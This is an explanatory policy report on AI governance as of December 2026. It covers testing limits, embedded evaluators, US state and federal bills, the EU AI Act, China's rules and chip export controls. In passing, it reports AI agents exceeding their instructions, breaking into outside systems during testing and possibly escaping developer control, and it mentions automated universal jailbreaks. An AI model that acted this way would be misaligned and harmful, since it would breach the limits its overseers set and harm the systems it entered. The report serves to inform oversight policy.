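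Testing alone cannot supply the missing evidence when the failure is rare. If a model completes *n* runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Those runs would cost roughly $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of a Zero Energy run, and the developer might replace the model a few months later.

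Nuclear and aviation engineers avoid this problem by calculating risk from the failure rates of parts, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates. Millions of copies of a model also share the same flaws, so a trick that defeats one will probably defeat the others. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

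A figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe would be mostly guesswork today, and a developer could use it to avoid scrutiny. Numerical limits make more sense for smaller, more frequent failures. A regulator could measure how often agents exceed their instructions on a standard set of tasks, set a maximum and lower it over time. Carl Walske's limits on accidental nuclear explosions were useful in the same way, because engineers could show that a particular weapon didn't meet them. For rare disasters, AISI has worked since 2024 on "safety cases", in which a developer gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Safety cases make the assumptions visible, but someone still has to decide how strong the argument must be.

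### Company thresholds measure something else

The leading developers have written their own thresholds, which can look like safety goals. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that a model would reach the "Critical" level for hacking if, among other things, it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general aim. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November, and AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported the rating.

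A threshold of this kind describes what a model can do, whereas a safety goal limits how often people get hurt. The threshold has the advantage of being easier to test before release, but it leaves out how many people use the model, who they are and how well the safeguards hold.

The consequences also differ. An airliner that fails the one-in-a-billion limit doesn't get a certificate, whereas OpenAI rated its model Critical and released it to the public with safeguards that the company itself considered sufficient. Those safeguards may well be good, but in February 2026 AISI described an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks, which work for almost any request, against the best-defended systems then available. If so much depends on the safeguards, a government that wanted a numerical goal might begin by requiring, for example, that they withstand expert attackers for a stated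 number of hours.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Government testers usually get access to a model late and briefly. AISI, for example, had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. Testers learn little about a model's training or about how a company uses its unreleased models internally. In late 2026, two developers let private evaluators examine such matters.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce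 and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence and authority. An examiner works for the government, has a legal right to see the bank's books and can bring in a regulator with the power to fine the bank. METR is there because Anthropic invited it. A company that found its evaluators too troublesome could decline to renew the agreement, though its reputation would suffer somewhat.

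METR nevertheless criticized Anthropic in its early work there. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Government testers who see only finished models would have struggled to discover this.

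But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, but outside readers can't judge it without seeing what the company removed. A government examiner with a security clearance could read the full version without publishing it, but neither CAISI nor AISI has a legal right to demand it.

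## Binding rules for AI developers in American states, Congress, the European Union and China

Some authorities have legal powers over AI developers, which the American and British testing centres lack. California, the European Union and China already have binding laws, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The laws differ most in what a company must do before it releases a model. In California, it must publish its own safety rules. In the EU, it must also test its most powerful models and reduce the serious risks. In China, it needs official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public.

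### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about four months for that. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main duties, several of which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes, are:

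- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and protecting unreleased models from theft, and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments before releasing it;
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public;
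- refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers.

The law largely lets the company decide what its framework contains. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because the state enforces the company's own commitments, a company that commits to little has few obligations to violate.

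An early dispute showed that whether a company has kept those promises can depend on their wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

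*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, defends the law's flexibility. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The report adds that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

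Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent breaks into another company's database and nobody gets hurt, the developer may have nothing to report, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 caused no deaths or injuries.

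SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law itself included no money to build the cluster, and access to it would not depend on following the safety rules.

New York's RAISE Act also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services,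 which normally supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers. New York also helps fund Empire AI, a computing centre for the state's universities.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Without audits, a state must rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. The delay gives auditors time to agree on methods, but the models they examine in 2028 will be very different from today's.

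### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law, but its proposals became much stronger during 2026. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, and noted that it offered the testing centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. But he thought the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws.

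Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. Developers would have more duties as they grew, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Who is covered | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model; report critical incidents |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have an annual audit |
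| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuous access to unredacted records |

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on preliminary findings, and for a renewable 90 days on a full written finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the government could not cite them to repeat its surprise use of export rules against Anthropic in June.

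Verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model that would add $100 billion to the economy would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $50 billion. This standard is looser than a nuclear-style safety goal, which would cap the chance of disaster however large the benefits were. The difference matters because the people harmed may not be the people who benefit.

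The July bill also let the regulator raise the size thresholds but not lower them. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028, and the bill would then impose no duties on its developer.

By September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another Senate draft would have given companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards, mandatory independent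 audits, and freedom for states to go further.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she summarised on November 19, would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally attached to the new version. Two rival proposals appeared within about two weeks. Hashim and colleagues compared all three and found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

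FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would check the models. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require all AI companies to have independent monitors inside them.

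The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gained abilities, or require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. One of the act's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican.

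SAFE AI is also the most ambitious on liability. If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing an ordinary task, the developer would be liable even though nobody had intended the attack. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would have to prove that the developer had been careless, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. The July version of FRONTIER relied on fines and gave victims no new right to sue. Victims still can't recover more than a company owns, so liability works better for break-ins than for catastrophes.

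All three proposals would in practice give the Commerce Department a dual mandate, because it also promotes AI exports and holds the government's Intel shares. A 2025 bill would have put testing in the Energy Department instead, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But that department runs the Genesis Mission and also has an interest in AI's success.

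Narrower bills each address one danger. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Lieu's office cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported the idea. Another bill would have the federal testing centre track how far AI can improve itself. Rep. George Whitesides's office presented it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for help pacing automated AI development.

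### The strictest proposal and a company's own

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw both AI that surpasses human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would apply to existing AI.

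Unlike a voluntary pause, a ban would bind every American developer at once, so no company would lose customers to a domestic rival by complying or risk an antitrust suit by agreeing to wait. But it would not bind developers abroad. Officials would also have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone had built one, and the traits that might make a system dangerous, such as skill at programming, are often the ones customers pay for.

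Anthropic proposed much weaker rules in a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

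Even then, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block the model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies would pay them. Bullock expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

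The draft usefully covered models that escape containment and risks from automated AI research, and Hashim thought it better than FRONTIER on company security. Anthropic also had grounds for wanting a judge involved, because the government had forced it to switch off two models without publishing a reason. But a judge could take weeks to hear evidence on a model that was already doing damage. After the backlash, the company said it would revise the draft's override of state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

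| Proposal | Approval before release | Who examines the model | Who can block it | Stronger state safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Required | Independent organisations | Regulator | Remain |
| SAFE AI | No licence, but must meet federal standards | Government evaluators | Secretary of Commerce | Remain |
| FRONTIER, revised | Not required | Independent organisations | Secretary of Commerce | Remain |
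| Anthropic's draft | Not required | Self-certified evaluators | Federal court | Overridden |

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will expire. Democrats take control in January, but President Trump can veto a bill and has so far preferred the voluntary accord that six developers signed in September. Under SAFE AI, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take effect only 18 months after passage.

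### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build with them. The rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The rules cover any developer that offers its model in the EU, so an American company has the same duties as a French one.

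Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give businesses that use the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and must then:

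- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole EU;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Under the code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. A breach by an AI agent that injured nobody could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

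The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million. California could fine the same company $1 million per violation. Under the July version of FRONTIER, fines of $1 million a day would have taken 300 days to reach the European maximum.

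The delays mostly concern a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as sorting job applications or controlling medical devices. Companies complained that the technical standards they needed were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission also proposed lighter paperwork for medium-sized companies and a softer duty to train staff in AI. It did not postpone the safety duties for the most powerful models.

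European governments also fund public computing. By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", sites built around public supercomputers where start-ups and researchers can train models. It also plans up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and wants to raise €20 billion for them. The EU budget can cover up to 17% of the capital cost and participating countries are to contribute at least as much, so private investors would have to supply much of the money. The €20 billion, spread over several years, is only about 3% of what five American companies may spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The money could still help universities and small companies, but it gives Europe little influence over how the leading models develop.

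### China

China's main rules for AI developers apply to services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued them in July 2023. A company that uses a model only for research or inside its own business does not have to register it. A public chatbot that could influence public opinion, which in practice means most of them, goes through a security review:

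1. The company tests its model against a national standard that lists 31 risks. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.
2. It sends the results to the provincial branch of the regulator, which can question the model itself.
3. The national regulator completes the review and publishes the names of services that pass.
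4. An app that uses an already registered model needs only a simpler local registration.

Officially this is a filing rather than a licence, but it works much like a licence because a company that launches without completing it can lose its service. The numerical limits, which are unusual among AI laws, apply to how often a model gives forbidden answers, not to the risk of an accident. The first category in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", and the government uses the same procedure to censor political speech and to check for discrimination and privacy violations. China's guidance on loss of control and other extreme risks, published in September 2025, is voluntary.

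Since September 2025, a separate rule has required companies to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. Regulators can issue warnings, order a company to correct a problem or suspend its service. Changes to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 raised the highest fines to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but a suspension would harm a large company far more.

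The same changes directed the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure while strengthening safety supervision. Under the AI Plus programme of August 2025, the government wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A state-backed AI investment fund started in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Local governments offer vouchers for computing, and some have subsidised electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. The prospect of this help gives a company more reason to satisfy its regulator than a fine of $1.4 million would.

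| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer and penalty | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | CalCompute, planned |
| New York, from 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents in 72 hours | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation | Empire AI, separate from the law |
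| Illinois, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit from 2028 | State authorities | No comparable computing plan in the law |
| European Union | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | AI Office; up to 3% of revenue, or withdrawal | AI factories and planned gigafactories |
| China | AI services for the public | Pass a security review; label content | Internet regulator; suspension, fines | AI Plus, state funds, cheap power and computing |

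### What anyone has measured so far

Good evidence on the effects of these laws is scarce. As of early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the EU had been able to fine model developers for four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. No published study appears to have measured what it costs a frontier developer to comply with any of them.

The size thresholds put compliance costs in proportion. Spending $5 million a year on compliance would take 1% of revenue for a company that only just met California's revenue threshold. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, it would equal 1.5% of average annual AI spending. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they exclude the cost of delay, which may be higher than that of the paperwork.

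There is slightly more evidence on market entry. China's regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025 and more than 700 by the end of that year, so a market can evidently become crowded even when services need a security review before launch. But many of these services were fairly cheap to build, and nobody has counted the companies that gave up or never applied. In Europe, most leading American developers accepted the code of practice and kept selling there, which suggests that they found the rules tolerable but is little evidence of how a start-up with ten employees would fare.

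The effect on safety is even harder to isolate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. But many leading companies promised to do this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before any of these laws required it, so the existence of a framework is not evidence that a law worked. A better test would be whether companies now find problems earlier or delay more releases because of the laws, but no public dataset records this. The Carnegie report expresses hope that California's incident reports will help. Several of its contributors have since gone to work for organizations with a direct interest in the answer, two at Anthropic and OpenAI and one at the state office that receives the reports, which suggests that governments and companies are competing for a small pool of experts.

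### For and against licensing

OpenAI once called for licensing of powerful models, according to CSIS. The best argument for licensing is that the developer must show a model is safe enough before putting it on the market, whereas under an emergency-order system such as FRONTIER's, a model is legal until the government shows that it is dangerous. The evidence about a new frontier model is nearly always uncertain, so the burden of proof determines whether the model can be sold. The developer also knows far more about the model than any official does, and licensing gives it a strong reason to share what it knows.

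Licensing would also reduce the pressure on companies to race, because a developer would lose less by taking another month to test if its rivals faced the same requirement. In the United States, the realistic alternative to licensing may be the current informal system, which lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a statute could provide.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows what the developer should have to prove. Without an agreed measure of risk like aviation's, a licensing office would rely on its own judgement or on paperwork, and either could lead it to block a useful model or approve a dangerous one. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. He wants independent verifiers to compete and be held accountable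 for real-world outcomes. That could work if verifiers lost money when a model they had approved caused harm. Otherwise, Bullock's warning about the least bothersome auditor would apply.

A licensing office would also need far more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of a requirement for review before release depends on the testing agency's capacity. The staffing problem looks fixable at the industry's present size. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. If each lab released six models a year and each review took 30 days, about two or three reviews would be under way at any time. But an agency with $10 million a year and no permanent head could not handle that workload well, and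 the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing slowed when its caseload grew much faster than its staff.

Large companies can afford a licensing process more easily than small ones, and may even welcome it for that reason. A high threshold exempts most start-ups, but not one about to become a serious competitor. Licensing also gives officials a way to punish a company they dislike. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this a practical worry. Giving companies a right to a prompt hearing and requiring the government to state its reasons would reduce the danger but not remove it.

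A licence required only at release would also fail to cover some of the incidents that prompted these bills. Several of the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during testing, and developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. SAFE AI covers internal use for this reason, although it is not a full licensing bill. MONITOR would require approval for release, but by then a model may already have spent months writing code on its developer's network.

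## Export controls on AI chips

State and European laws regulate what developers do with their models. The US government also tries to limit who can build powerful models, by restricting exports of the chips used to train and run them, with China as the main target.

Software exports are hard to control, as the limits on encryption showed. An AI model is a file that a thief can carry on a few disks. Advanced chips are easier to control because a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. All three companies depend on American technology, so the US government claims authority over the chips even when they ship directly from Taiwan to the buyer.

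Export controls are also easier to enforce when the quantities are large. A server with eight Nvidia chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so a smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would have to move about 160 tonnes of equipment, and the buyer would need a building with enough electricity to run it.

### How a performance threshold works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, sorts chips mainly by a score called total processing performance. This is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, but each counts half as much, so the score stays the same.

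The first rules, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China a chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and then the H800, which had the same processing scores as the originals but slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

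In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections. It also limited performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers from avoiding the rule by using many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but reads its memory faster than the far more powerful H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, because the chip must repeatedly fetch much of the model from memory while generating an answer.

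| Chip | Score | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Designed to fit the 2023 limits; needed a licence from April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

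The last three rows follow from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before this rule, BIS presumed that it would deny licences for all three chips. It now considers each application for a chip that scores under 21,000 and has a memory speed below 6,500, if the exporter meets several conditions:

- Shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers.
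- The sale may not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The Chinese buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

Both limits are just above the MI325X's figures, so BIS seems to have set them to fit products that the President had already decided to allow.

### From worldwide caps to a share of the money

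The Biden administration extended the licensing system to most of the world in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule let 18 close allies and partners buy chips fairly freely, capped most other countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, and kept the near-ban on sales to China. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. American companies and friendly governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so companies were unsure for eighteen months which parts still applied.

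Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, largely on stock it could no longer sell. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and asking whether it had "backdoors", which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s between August and October, so 15% would have been less than $8 million.

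According to JD Supra, Trump said on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD could sell it the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% cut of the sales. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The government collects the 25% as an import tariff, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging for a licence. The chips come from Taiwan, and the January rule requires them to pass through the United States for testing, where the tariff applies on entry. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes broad exemptions for American data centres and start-ups, so the tariff falls mainly on chips going on to China.

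### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can use chips that never enter China by renting time on them over the internet, for example in Malaysia. BIS closed part of this gap on November 19, 2026. Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though buyers with an American parent company can avoid this requirement.

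"Significant" means chips with a combined score of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. On 760, training would have taken about five months if it slowed in proportion. The limit therefore permits training on the scale of a leading Chinese model from 2024, but not on the scale of a frontier model in 2026. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by splitting a large cluster in two. A developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training but workable for running a finished model.

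The rule gives the government less control over chips that are already abroad. Data centres serving Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should persuade operators that want to keep buying American chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment.

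The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom say that others wrote their rules, so the credit may mean that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to handle the issue alone.

### Smuggling and the December hearings

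Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally, because servers are hard to trace once they leave their first buyer. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The case that moved Congress involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert American technology to China, which the company denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. According to a headline in The Information, the resulting chip sales to China exceeded $7 billion. If that is right, the case is more than forty times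 as large as the December 2025 case. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia brought him back eleven days later.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

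In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He is probably right about the second point, since Nvidia has no power to search a warehouse in Malaysia. But a seller also has little financial reason to question a large order closely.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

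The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have tightened the rules by making chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The House's final defence bill released on December 8, 2026, contained three stronger measures. Defence bills nearly always pass, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign this one with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending.

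The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the first version would have let lawmakers review sales to adversaries of chips at least as advanced as the H20, much as they review arms sales. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, with a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. The final text shortens the ban to 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny such sales, so the ban would mainly stop Trump from changing the policy, as he considered doing in August 2025. The ban would expire in mid-2028, when the first Blackwell chips will be more than three years old.

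The Chip Security Act requires companies to track their exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on each chip, such as a signal that verifies its location. The department could choose periodic audits instead. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the owner of smuggled chips could move them before an expected audit. Nvidia already has tracking software, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it.

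The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that Congress had softened this measure but that it would still stop exports of several critical tools (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill also tells the Commerce Department to require a licence for remote access, which would make the November rule harder for a later administration to drop. When the Senate took up the three measures in July, a Chinese embassy spokesman said that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served no one's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

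### Do sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world's AI runs on American technology. Chinese programmers who write for Nvidia's chips get used to its software and find it hard to switch. If Washington blocks their access to those chips, they have to write for chips from Huawei, China's leading maker, which then gets the revenue and experience to improve. Foreign sales also help pay for Nvidia's research.

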